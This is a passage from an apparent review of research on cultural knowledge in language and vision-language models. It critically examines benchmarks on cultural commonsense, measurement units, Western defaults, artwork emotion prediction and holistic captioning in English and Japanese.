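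Running the same prompt again adds much less. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from one run to twenty raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. If answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ and there are n runs of each, the effective number of answers is the total divided by

1 + ρ(n − 1).

Suppose a study asks each of four questions 100 times and ρ is 0.9. The divisor is 1 + 0.9 × 99 = 90.1, so the 400 answers carry about as much information as 4.4 independent ones.

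Refusals need to be reported separately for each question. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions about abortion and homosexuality, on which countries differ greatly, in all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's versions. Dropping such questions changes what the test measures, and rewording them can too. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" to get around AceGPT's refusals, which made this the noisiest question in the survey. With the original wording, its median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

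Studies that place a model on a cultural map should also show the region it moves within as wording and tone vary. If that region includes both Finland and Japan, the study can't establish which country the model resembles, though it might still show that the model is far from Jordan. Only three of the fourteen earlier instruments that Didenko and colleagues reviewed had any reliability statistics.

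Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their methods before they collect data and invite others to try to overturn the results. A researcher who chose between a neutral and a combative prompt after seeing the map each produced could largely decide which countries a model like Mistral-7B appeared to resemble.

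## Whether models use the cultural commonsense they know

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. GPT-4o had the local fact but did not use it when the language of the question was the only cue to the country.

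An answer that doesn't fit the user's culture can have two causes. If the model lacks the knowledge, developers can train it on more text from that culture, or someone can put the facts in the prompt. If the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, more training text may not help, and it would be better to name the country or train the model to act on what it has inferred about the user. A test that names the country in every question can only detect missing knowledge.

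### What models knew in 2024

Shen and colleagues ran that kind of test on eight models from four families (GPT, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon). They asked about China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States, in English and in a main language of each country. One item asked which side of a car the driver's seat is on in China, with the options right, left, front and back. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right. GPT-4 was the strongest model overall:

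| Country | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese, Hindi, Farsi or Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | – |
| China | 85% | 89% |
| India | 81% | 70% |
| Iran | 44% | 51% |
| Kenya | 53% | 45% |

The prompts named the country, so the low scores for Iran and Kenya probably reflect missing knowledge. But GPT-4 evidently had the facts about India when asked in English, and its score still fell from 81% to 70% when Shen and colleagues switched to another language. Most of the weaker models' scores fell much further.

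They also tested general commonsense, with statements such as "Water freezes into ice when cooled", and asked whether each was true in a given country. GPT-4 accepted 87% or 88% of the statements in English, whichever country the prompt named. In another task, the models read a statement, for example that plants require potassium, and picked which of the five countries it was most likely true in. An unbiased model would pick each country about 20% of the time. GPT-4 picked the United States 59% of the time and Iran 1%, and the eight models together picked the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya.

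Shen and colleagues conclude that models wrongly associate general commonsense with a few dominant countries. But the association may be shallow, because the prompt required a single country and the researchers discarded replies that correctly said the statement was true everywhere. GPT-4's answers in the other task also suggest that it did not treat water as behaving differently in Iran.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

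The best models now do well on multiple-choice questions about country-level norms. *CultureForest* (2026) has 5,378 questions about norms in 53 countries and regions, covering greetings, family, religion, business and other parts of everyday life. All fourteen leading models it tested scored above 90%, including GPT-5.2 (92%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (96%). Each model's accuracy still differed by 11 to 29 points between its best and worst countries.

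Regional benchmarks are harder. IndoCulture covers eleven Indonesian provinces and ArabCulture covers thirteen Arab countries. In both, the model picks the most fitting of three continuations of a description of an everyday situation, so guessing gets about 33%. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models with at most nine billion parameters. The best scored 66% on IndoCulture and 57% on ArabCulture, and half were at chance on ArabCulture. These are small models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

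*Common to Whom?* (2026) questions whether a country is the right unit for measuring cultural commonsense. It collected answers to questions about everyday customs from different regions of India, and the answers matched across all the regions on only 39.4% of the questions. Models' accuracy was between 13.4% and 20.9%. They captured the broad custom but missed the regional details. A model could therefore be right about India as a whole and still be wrong about customs in the user's region.

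### Extracting a graph of cultural commonsense

Tonga and colleagues tried to write down what a model knows about a culture by prompting GPT-4o for if–then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, on 65 subjects. Each statement links two actions. The link can be what a person does next, what they must do first, what happens to them, what other people do next, or how the action affects other people.

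They then had GPT-4o fill in the steps between two linked actions and extend the chain beyond the last one, in three rounds. They merged new actions with nearly identical ones already in the collection, which joined separate chains into a graph. They wanted to capture customs that unfold in order, such as the steps from a proposal to a wedding in Indonesia, which a list of separate facts would miss.

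They did all this in English and again in each country's own language. Two native speakers per country then judged samples. These are the percentages of positive judgements, with English first:

| Country | Specific to the culture | Correct | Coherent as a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 81 / 59 | 87 / 85 | 70 / 60 |
| Egypt | 57 / 13 | 89 / 83 | 96 / 90 |
| Japan | 73 / 56 | 88 / 83 | 43 / 64 |
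| Indonesia | 40 / 42 | 81 / 71 | 72 / 74 |

Tonga and colleagues conclude that models express cultural knowledge best in English. The table supports this for correctness, but not for coherence, where the local-language chains were slightly better on average (72% against 70%). The large differences in the first column may partly reflect the text's apparent audience. When GPT-4o describes Egyptian life in English, it is in effect explaining Egypt to foreigners, so it may focus on what is distinctive. In Arabic it may describe an ordinary day. The Arabic was also Modern Standard Arabic, which is shared by the whole Arab world and so is a weak cue for Egypt in particular.

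To test whether the graph could help other models, Tonga and colleagues looked up the statements or chains closest to each benchmark question and added them to the prompt. On IndoCulture, this raised the twelve models' average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points. On ArabCulture, statements in Arabic raised it by 0.4 points, and the other three versions lowered it by 0.7 to 1.5. Individual models' accuracy changed much more. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49% to 60% on ArabCulture with Arabic statements, while the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 57% to 43%.

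One likely reason for the poor results on ArabCulture is that the Arabic part of the graph describes only Egypt, while the questions cover thirteen countries. An Egyptian wedding custom could easily mislead a model about a Moroccan one.

The graph helped more with writing. Three small models wrote short stories in English set in China, Egypt or Indonesia, and human raters scored the stories from 1 to 10 for cultural relevance. Adding a chain from the graph raised the score in all nine combinations of model and country. The score for Llama 3.1 8B's stories about Egypt rose from 6.3 to 8.7. A story can use any authentic detail, unlike a multiple-choice question, which needs one particular fact.

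### Weak language or weak knowledge

If models answer questions about a culture better in English than in the culture's own language, that counts against the idea that a prompt's language gives access to the culture's commonsense. But a model that reads Telugu poorly will do badly on any question in Telugu, whatever it knows about Telugu speakers' lives. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a model's general ability in a language from the effect of the language on access to cultural knowledge, using about 80 models and 13 languages.

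They used general questions, which need no local knowledge, and cultural questions, and asked both in English and in the local language. For each model they estimated an ability θ, defined so that the chance of answering a question of difficulty b correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)). They then calculated

knowledge gap = (θ local − θ English, cultural questions) − (θ local − θ English, general questions).

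For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources in the study, the average is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. If a model answered 70% of both general and cultural questions correctly in English, switching to the local language would lower its accuracy to about 41% on general questions but only to 64% on cultural ones. The drop on cultural questions is much smaller than the model's weak grasp of the language would predict.

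The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the model-language pairs that Zhang and colleagues report. In the strongest models, which perform almost as well in other languages as in English, the advantage often appeared in the plain scores too. This could explain why GPT-4 did better on questions about China in Chinese than in English, while weaker models did not.

However, the general questions come from an English exam set that others translated into the local languages, while the cultural questions were written in the local languages and Zhang and colleagues had a model translate them into English. The models therefore do relatively well on each set in the language it was written in. Poor translation or leaks of the original questions into the training data could produce the same pattern without any special link between a language and its culture. General questions originally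 written in Telugu or Nepali would help settle this.

### Recognising the user's country and choosing the unit

Miao and colleagues tested directly whether models use what they know about units of measurement, which are fixed within most countries. Their dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 conversations built from 172 images and set in ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

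Each conversation comes in six versions: two without cultural cues, three with one or two implicit cues, and one in which the user names their country. In two separate tasks, the models inferred the user's country and answered a question about the image. Only the unit in that answer counted towards the score.

The study's motivating example is a user who asks what temperature to set an oven to. The same (very cool) oven is at 40 °C or at 40 × 9/5 + 32 = 104 °F. An ideal speaker would weigh each possible country B by how likely it is, given the conversation X:

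P(unit | X) = Σ P(unit | X, B) × P(B | X), summed over the countries B.

Suppose a model infers from the cues that a user is 90% likely to be French and 10% likely to be American. It should then give Celsius a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. For a user who is 90% likely to be American, the figure is 0.1. A model that identifies both users but tells both "40 °C" has inferred P(B | X) but not used it, so its answer to the French user is right only by luck.

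With one cue, the best model in each family identified the user's country about 80% of the time, up from almost never without a cue, and with two cues it was nearly always right. The models' choice of unit improved much more slowly. Even when the user had named their country, the models chose the wrong unit more often than they misidentified the country. Llama 3.2 11B hardly seemed to connect the country with the unit.

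The prompt told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, so failing to do so is less excusable than it would be for an ordinary chatbot. The prompt also required a single value and unit, which ruled out the sensible reply "40 °C (104 °F)".

A model could raise its overall accuracy a great deal just by using metric units more consistently, without adapting to the user. Most of the ten countries use the metric system, so a program that always answered in metric units and gave prices in dollars would be right in about 74% of the 3,672 conversations about units and prices. Without cues, the models scored only about 30% to 60%. Separate results for American users, and for prices, would be a better test of adaptation.

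People also made mistakes when Miao and colleagues asked them to play the chatbot. Participants chose the right unit 91% of the time for users from the country they had lived in, but only 75% of the time for American users mixed in as a check. These figures exclude participants whose answers were mostly wrong, so the true rates are probably lower.

### When reasoning helps

The models chose units more accurately when allowed to reason before answering, and more accurately still when told explicitly to work out the user's background first. With that instruction, they chose the unit about as accurately as they inferred the country, or better. The remaining gap was small for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 31B, but larger for the smaller Qwen and Gemma models.

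The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Miao and colleagues searched it for sentences that used the user's country to justify the unit, such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". With the explicit instruction, they found such sentences in 97% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers, 71% of the 8B version's, and 3% of the smallest Gemma model's. Because the search looked for words like "so" and "therefore", it missed some cases where a model made the connection without them.

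So the larger models had both pieces of knowledge and could combine them, but often didn't unless told to. This is easy to fix, at least for units.

Reasoning is much less useful for social norms. In *CultureForest*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with its thinking mode on than off at all three levels of difficulty. Tonga and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points on IndoCulture and 4.6 on ArabCulture. (The ArabCulture figure is suspect. All three instruction-tuned models fell from about 50% or more to just over 34%, which looks more like a problem with how they gave their answers than with their reasoning.)

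Differences between the tasks could explain this. Once a model identifies the country as France, Celsius follows directly. A question about how to behave at a business meeting in Afghanistan may involve several norms, and the model has to select the relevant ones and combine them into one answer. Miao and colleagues also told the models which steps to take, while an ordinary thinking mode leaves the model to find them.

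### Knowing a norm and acting on it

*CultureForest* tries to measure this for norms. Each question rests on three norms, one of them being, for instance, that bargaining is an acceptable way to negotiate in Afghanistan. A model counts as knowing a norm if it marks the norm as true and its negation as false. If K is the share of the three norms that the model knows, its chance of answering correctly is

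P(correct) = Σ P(correct | K = k) × P(K = k), for k = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

A model's accuracy depends on how well it uses its knowledge of cultural norms as well as on how much it knows. Leading models did better on questions where they knew most of the norms, but GPT-5.2, the most accurate of them in this analysis, knew the smallest share of the norms. Putting the three norms in the prompt improved every model's score but did not remove the errors, so missing knowledge does not explain all of them. The smallest Qwen models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, did hardly any better on questions where they knew the norms.

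The size of the problem is less certain. *CultureForest* reports that scores fall sharply when models judge each of the four options separately instead of choosing the best one, with GPT-5.2 dropping from 92% to 53%. But when models judge the options separately, they get credit only if all four judgements are right. A model that judged each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would score 0.85⁴ ≈ 52%. Much of the fall may therefore come from the stricter scoring.

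In the hardest version, the models write their own advice and a small trained model checks it against each norm. GPT-5.2's answers followed the strictest norms 66% of the time, broke them 0.5% of the time, and otherwise neither followed nor broke them. Its usual shortfall was therefore an omission rather than offensive advice. Some omissions would matter to a user, but others lower the score even when the advice is good, as when advice about a meeting in Kabul doesn't mention bargaining.

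### Odd defaults, and words like "morning" and "few"

CAPRI's conversations without cues also show what models assume about an unknown user. When asked for the user's country, the models most often named none. When they did name one, it was usually the United States, and Qwen3-VL-32B named it 94% of the time. Yet their units were mostly metric, contrary to American practice. Prices were the exception, and Gemini gave all of them in dollars.

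This is evidence against the simplest version of the Western default, in which the model answers everything as if the user were American. The defaults seem to differ by subject, and word frequency explains only some of them. Miao and colleagues searched a large collection of web text and found "USD" about twice as often as all other currencies in the study combined. But about 70% of units of speed were imperial, so frequency alone would predict a default of miles per hour.

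The remaining 1,320 conversations tested words whose meaning is a matter of degree. Given an image of a clock, models chose between "morning", "noon", "afternoon", "evening" and "night". Given an image of something like a basket of eggs, they chose between "few", "some", "half", "most" and "almost all". Earlier research found that people in different countries use such words differently, but the study had no human answers to these items, so it could measure only whether the models' answers changed.

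Answers for different countries diverged more as cues accumulated, but the detailed results for Gemini suggest that the cues were not activating local usage. On ten clock images, the first cue changed an answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, and the second moved the boundary between "noon" and "afternoon" for seven. If the cues had activated each country's own usage, the changes should have differed between countries.

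The answers about quantities were also hard to interpret. Gemini described the number of eggs in a basket as "some". It changed this to "half" for a user called Lucas who mentioned samba, but went back to "some" when the user said "I am from Brazil".

Miao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's defaults are closest to Chinese usage, in keeping with its Chinese developer. Naming China changed 1.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers, compared with 3.8% for naming the United States. With 132 items per country, those percentages represent two and five answers, far too few to support the idea.

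### What it takes to activate a culture's commonsense

These results make it harder to say that a framing simply "activates" a culture. A cue can lead a model to recognise the user's country without changing its choice of unit, and an instruction that corrects the unit may not correct how the model interprets "evening". Lu and colleagues found that a model can sound more interdependent in Chinese, but such a model might still quote a Chinese user a price in dollars.

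Language seems to be a weak cue for everyday facts. In a small test, Miao and colleagues translated the conversations about prices into French, Korean and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL-32B then identified the user's country almost every time, but it still gave 29% of the prices in dollars when the conversation had no other cues, and 5% when it had two.

Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar weakness using questions with one American and one local option, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". When the question was in Bengali, French, Russian or Turkish, Gemma 2 9B chose the local option 55% to 62% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the prompt also named the country, it did so 86% to 91% of the time. Similarly, in English, it chose the American option 60% of the time when no country was named and 90% of the time when the prompt named the United States. This model's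 difficulty therefore came more from the lack of a clearly stated country than from a firm American default.

Adding a single word, such as the name of a local dish, city, currency or object, greatly reduced the gap in results between prompts that named the country and prompts that didn't, in all seven models. However, in a two-option test, a word like "lira" could make the Turkish answer more likely just by association.

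Veselovsky and colleagues also steered Gemma by adding a vector to its activations, as Dang and colleagues did with values. A vector calculated only from questions about people's names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%. This suggests that the model has a general way of making answers local, which the language of the prompt only partly activates.

Open questions also let models list several countries' answers. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in twelve languages without naming a country, such as what the emergency phone number is. In the languages other than English, 50% of replies included the American answer, although it would be correct for the language's own countries only 26% of the time.

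In most of these cases, the model gave the local answer but added the American one. This happened in 17.5% of replies, as when a model listed the dialling codes of Korea, the United States and Japan for someone asking in Korean. In 6.5% of replies, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a question in French about when "the constitution" was signed got the answer 1787. Replacing the local answer is clearly worse for the user than adding the American one, which is mostly clutter and may even be reasonable when the user's location is unclear.

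Instruction tuning seems to encourage models to list several answers. The tuned models gave more answers per question than their untuned versions, and the models whose lists grew most also had the largest increase in American answers. Models still made some of these American errors when the prompt named the country. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time on such prompts, Mor-Lan and colleagues found that American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes of the more accurate models.

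## Whether vision-language models see images through a culture

Miao and colleagues kept cultural clues out of their photographs, but other researchers have studied what models make of the pictures themselves.

The claim that a VLM sees images through a culture could mean three things. The model may recognise things from some cultures more reliably than things from others. It may describe pictures the way people from one culture would, for instance by starting with the background. Or it may judge what a picture means, or how it makes people feel, as members of one culture would. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a model that cannot name an Iranian fire festival may still describe the bonfire as an Iranian would.

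### Whose festivals and objects models recognise

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built the broadest test of recognition in *CultureVLM*, with 19,682 dishes, festivals, landmarks and other items from 188 countries and regions. GPT-4o selected the items from Wikipedia and wrote the questions, and human annotators checked the test set. All sixteen models tested did best on the Americas, followed by Europe and Oceania, and worst on Asia and Africa.

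A smaller test suggests that fame matters more than region. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 77 photographs of fires, most of them from festivals. Every model recognised Burning Man, the American desert festival, in at least 60% of its photographs. Every model scored zero on Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, and none scored above 15% on the Iranian festival Sadeh. But none scored above 10% on the Scottish festival Samhuinn either. Some festivals had only a handful of photographs, so the exact percentages mean little.

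Ten of the photographs showed emergencies such as wildfires. Qwen2.5-VL 72B got three of these wrong and mistook one wildfire for Guy Fawkes Night. The prompt encouraged this mistake, because it asked the models to identify "the cultural event or tradition" in the image. Yu and colleagues chose that wording as a stress test, and GPT-4o still got all ten right.

Museum objects reverse the usual ranking of regions. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4.1-mini photographs of 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty and asked it to name the culture each came from. Its answer matched the museum's record for 80% of the East Asian objects but only 25% of those from the Americas. The museums list 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as American, but the model tended to label them European. This mistake is reasonable when American artists worked in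 European styles. A model's score for a region therefore depends on how distinctive the chosen objects look, as well as on how much the model has learned about the region.

### Six models built to find the cause

These tests compare finished models, which differ in too many ways to reveal why a gap exists. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, built their own models so that they could change one thing at a time. They measured Western bias as a ratio:

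bias = (score on Western examples) / (score on East Asian examples)

If a model answers 55.5% of Western questions and 47.6% of East Asian ones correctly, its bias is 0.555 / 0.476 ≈ 1.17. A model with equal scores has a bias of 1.

The models performed three tasks. In the first, they named household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions about photographs. In the third, they predicted the emotions that English and Chinese speakers said they felt when looking at works of art in the ArtELingo dataset. Because both groups judged the same works, this task tests which group's reactions a model predicts rather than which culture's images it can recognize.

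Ananthram and colleagues first tested six existing models. Over 90% of the ratios were above 1, and prompting in Chinese lowered the ratio in only 15 of 30 comparisons. Some of these ratios are meaningless because both scores are close to zero. For example, one LLaVA model prompted in Chinese named about 0.4% of the Dollar Street objects correctly in each region, but its ratio of 0.897 counts as the largest reduction in bias on that version of the task.

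They then built the controlled models. A VLM of this kind joins an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to a language model that has already learned from text. Further training on images paired with text teaches the two parts to work together. Ananthram and colleagues kept the encoder and the training recipe fixed and varied the following:

- the base language model, which was either Llama 2 (about 90% English text and 0.13% Chinese) or Baichuan 2 (a balanced mix of the two)
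- the language of the image-text training data, which was English, Chinese or half of each
- the language of the prompt

Two base models and three sets of image-text data gave six VLMs. These are the bias ratios for the models whose image-text data was all in the language of the prompt:

| Task | Llama 2, English | Llama 2, Chinese | Baichuan 2, English | Baichuan 2, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
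| Naming objects (English- and Chinese-speaking countries) | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| Questions about photographs (same split) | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.17 |
| Emotions in art, all works | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 1.16 |
| Emotions in art, opposite reactions | 3.45 | 2.47 | 2.72 | 1.23 |

The last row covers only works that one group found positive and the other negative. Translation is unlikely to explain these disagreements, since a Chinese word for "contentment" may not mean quite the same as the English one but would probably still name a pleasant feeling.

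### What the ratios hide

The columns of the table differ in training data as well as prompt language. The models prompted in Chinese were trained on Chinese image-text data, and those prompted in English were trained on English data. The models trained on half of each are a cleaner test of the effect of prompt language, because the same model answered in both languages.

In object naming, the Baichuan 2 models' bias, measured as the ratio of their accuracy on Western photographs to their accuracy on Chinese ones, rose from 1.074 when prompted in English to 1.190 when prompted in Chinese (p = 0.035). Accuracy fell on both sets, from 75.7% to 69.7% on the Western photographs and from 70.5% to 58.5% on the Chinese ones. This contradicts Ananthram and colleagues' general conclusion that prompting in a culturally closer language reduces the bias. In the Baichuan 2 model trained on both languages,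 however, the ratio barely changed, from 1.125 to 1.106. The increase may come from the Chinese image-text data, which was machine-translated, or from chance, since this was one of twelve such comparisons. Either way, the prompt's language seems to have little effect on whether a model recognises an everyday object such as a toothbrush.

For questions about photographs, the ratio of the Western score to the East Asian score fell from 1.45 to 1.17. About half of that fall came from the East Asian score rising from 42.8% to 47.6%, and the rest came from the Western score dropping from 62.0% to 55.5%. With a wider set of countries, the East Asian score did not rise (38.9% and 38.7%), and the ratio fell only because the model did worse on the Western questions.

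The size of these ratios is also doubtful. In the narrower comparison, all the Western questions came from one benchmark and all the East Asian ones from another. The Western photographs came from COCO, a large collection that also supplied training pictures for the models. A ratio above 1 could therefore mean that the Western questions were easier or that the pictures were more like the training data. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model was tested on the same questions.

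The results for art are much stronger. On the works with opposite reactions, the Baichuan 2 model trained on both languages matched the Chinese speakers' emotion 4.0% of the time when prompted in English and 24.2% when prompted in Chinese. Random choice among the eight emotions would match about 12.5%, so in English the model tended to give the opposite reaction to Chinese viewers. The corresponding Llama 2 model improved only from 5.0% to 8.7%. Prompting in Chinese made a large difference only when the base model had learned from a lot of Chinese text.

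It is less clear whether Chinese text also helps when the prompt is in English. Ananthram and colleagues report that it does, and the first and third columns of the table support this for art. But among the models trained on both languages, Baichuan 2 had a higher bias in English than Llama 2 on the opposite reactions (5.5 compared with 4.4). The study also used only two base models, which differ in vocabulary, tuning and the undisclosed contents of their training text, as well as in the amount of Chinese.

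Ananthram and colleagues also examined the models' intermediate layers with the "logit lens", which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words it would produce if processing stopped there. When the models wrote Chinese, Llama 2's intermediate layers corresponded almost entirely to English words, while Baichuan 2's corresponded to words in both languages. This fits the idea that Llama 2 can write Chinese without drawing on much that it learned from Chinese text.

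### Judging emotions in 2026

Those models had seven billion parameters and date from 2023. *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen newer models on about 680 artworks, a tenth of a collection of 6,792 that includes many from China, Japan, Korea, India and the Islamic world. Native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic chose emotions for the artworks, and each language group's majority choice for an artwork became that group's label. For one artwork, in which a solitary figure watches the moon, the Chinese speakers mostly saw loneliness and chose sadness, while the English and Arabic speakers chose contentment.

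The models had to predict the emotion for a given group. These are some of their accuracies:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 51% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 51% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50% | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the benchmark | 66% | 76% | 61% |

All sixteen models did best on the English labels, and nearly all did worst on the Arabic ones. No model could score 100%, because the majority emotion received only 70% to 76% of a group's votes on average. That share is about the same for English and Arabic speakers, so it cannot explain why the models did so much worse on Arabic.

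The last row rules out another explanation, that Chinese viewers' reactions are harder to predict. After training on other artworks from the benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B predicted the Chinese viewers' reactions better than the English speakers', and the other open models showed the same reversal. This suggests that before the training, the models either had not learned the information needed to predict Chinese viewers' reactions or did not use it.

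Chen and colleagues also added notes to the prompt on what things like a full moon or a crane evoke in each culture. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the Chinese labels rose from 42% to 61%. But the notes were based partly on emotion counts from the benchmark's own training data, so they may have given the model information about this group's labeling habits as well as about Chinese culture. The three groups gave the same label to only 14% of the whole collection, and some of that disagreement may be over the emotion words themselves.

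Inferring what people in a picture think or feel is a different skill from predicting how viewers feel. Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, tested ten models on the first skill with 5,095 multiple-choice questions about what people in culturally varied scenes believe, intend or feel. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 94% right, compared with 98% for people on a sample of the questions.

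This hardly tests whether a model uses the image, since the same model scored 95.7% with the image and 94.6% without it on questions about images from an earlier cultural benchmark. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute the small difference to their own precaution of having reviewers remove demeaning content. The right answer was therefore usually the most positive one, and a model could pick it without the image. Each question also has only one correct answer, so the questions cannot measure whether a model interprets a scene as a Nigerian or a Norwegian would.

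### Photographs as a cue to values

A photograph might also change how a model answers an unrelated question. In *Beyond Words*, Yadav, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave World Values Survey questions to three LLaVA models with 13, 34 and 72 billion parameters. In one condition, they told the model that it was someone from a named country. In the other, they showed it a picture from that country, for example of food or a landmark, and asked it to guess where the picture was from before answering. They then scored how closely the model's probabilities for the answer options matched the real distribution of answers in that country, with 1 meaning identical.

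Averaged over all the questions, the figures obtained with a picture and with the country's name differed by at most 0.03 for each of the ten countries. For the 34B model, the figures for Nigeria were 0.65 with the name and 0.68 with a picture. Yadav and colleagues kept only pictures whose country the model could identify, so the picture may have just been another way of naming the country. They report no condition without either cue, so we can't tell how much each one changed the answers.

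The changes were larger on individual topics, but inconsistent. Pictures brought the 13B model's answers on social values 44% closer to Nigeria's than the country's name did, but moved its answers on gender 31% further from China's.

The researchers repeated the test with family photographs from eight countries, which they divided into richer (such as Brazil and the United States) and poorer (such as India and Nigeria). They conclude that the models match richer countries better. In their results, averaged over the fifteen topics, replacing the country's name with a family photograph changed the match as follows:

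| Model | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| 13B | −0.1% | −3.5% |
| 34B | +1.4% | +0.3% |
| 72B | +2.1% | +0.5% |

Photographs of families from richer countries were more useful at every model size, but the differences are small compared with the variation between topics. The 72B model's largest improvement, 28%, was for the poorer countries on questions about politics. Some countries had only five to eight photographs. Three of the four poorer countries are in South Asia, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of wealth from that of region. Comparing photographs of rich and poor households within one country would separate them.

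### English and Japanese captions

The second claim, about manner, rests on the idea that East Asians attend more to the background. Hu and colleagues' models went against this pattern when describing an underwater scene, but Sabir and colleagues report captions that follow it. They had several models describe 5,000 COCO photographs in English or Japanese, then used GPT-4o to identify captions that began with the background, which they counted as holistic.

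GPT-4o wrote holistic captions 19.8% of the time in English and 28.6% in Japanese. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 13.5% and 21.1%. In Spanish, GPT-4o scored 19.1%, about the same as in English. VILA-JP, a model developed specifically for Japanese, scored only 16.9%, lower than GPT-4o in English. This is evidence against the idea that Japanese training text teaches a model to look at pictures as Japanese people do.

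The translation test by Sabir and colleagues undermines this measure. Machine translation into Japanese raised the holistic share of human-written English captions from 12.34% to 27.54%. Human-made Japanese captions for COCO scored 27.48%, so translation alone reproduced the whole difference between the two languages. Translating the Japanese captions into English lowered their share to 16.26%. The article describes the human-made Japanese captions as professional translations from English. If so, they too reflect what English speakers noticed.

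Word order is the likely reason. English usually puts a phrase describing location after the noun, as in "a small plane against a sunset sky", while Japanese puts it before the noun, roughly "sunset-sky-as-background small plane". One of VILA-JP's captions has this Japanese form, and Sabir and colleagues list it as starting with the background. An English caption describing the same plane and sky would start with the object.

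GPT-4o's Japanese caption for the motorcycle on the beach described the sand and palm trees in a separate sentence before it mentioned the motorcycle, which Japanese grammar does not require. But the measure cannot distinguish such a choice from the word order of an ordinary Japanese noun phrase.

The judge adds another problem. Three native Japanese speakers rated the Japanese captions for 200 photographs:

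| Captions by | Human raters | GPT-4o as judge | OpenAI's o3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-JP | 15.3% holistic | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 17.8% holistic | 29.0% | 26.5% |

The human raters scored the two models almost the same, although the LLM judges rated them clearly differently. People also rated GPT-4o's Japanese captions as much less holistic than GPT-4o did as a judge. People did not rate the English captions, so it is unclear whether they would see any difference between the languages. The gap between GPT-4o's English and Japanese captions also depended on the examples in the judge's instructions. It was 8.8 points with a balanced set of example captions and 4.4 with a random set.

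Captions of 1,000 photographs taken in Japan were far more holistic than those of the COCO photographs, at 73% for GPT-4o in Japanese. Sabir and colleagues attribute this to the photographs' cultural content. But the holistic share of the English captions also rose, from 20% to 58%, and the two sets differ in composition. The researchers filtered the COCO set for pictures with clearly detectable objects and chose the Japanese set to include scenes where the background dominates. Captions of such scenes will probably begin with the background wherever the photographs were taken.

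### Separating grammar from attention

The simplest improvement would be to compare captions in the same language. A researcher could have a model describe each photograph once in Japanese and once in English, and then translate the English caption into Japanese. Both captions would then follow Japanese grammar:

attention effect = (holistic share of original Japanese captions) − (holistic share of English captions translated into Japanese)

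For the human-made captions, this difference is 27.48 − 27.54, or practically zero. Sabir and colleagues did not translate GPT-4o's captions. If translation added the same 15.2 points to its English captions as it did to the human ones, the result would be about 35%, which is higher than the 28.6% for the captions it wrote in Japanese. GPT-4o would then start with the background slightly less often in Japanese than its English captions would suggest. This is only a rough guess because GPT-4o's captions are longer than the human ones, but translating them would be an easy way to check. Translating the Japanese captions into English and comparing everything in English would show whether translation itself distorts the result.

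A second change would be to score what a caption contains instead of what it mentions first. Masuda and Nisbett counted how much people reported about the background. For captions, one could list every object, background detail and relation in the photograph beforehand, then count how many of each the caption mentions. The captions would need to be of similar length, or longer ones would seem more holistic because they mention more of everything.

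An even better test would ask for a yes or no instead of a sentence, so that word order in the answer could not affect the results. The researcher could show a model two versions of a photograph that differ in one detail, either in the main object or in the background, and ask whether they are the same. If the model detected more background changes when asked in Japanese than in English, with no similar gain for objects, that would be good evidence of a difference in attention. Japanese and American participants should see the same photographs, to check whether these pictures produce the human pattern at all.

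### Descriptions that belong to no culture

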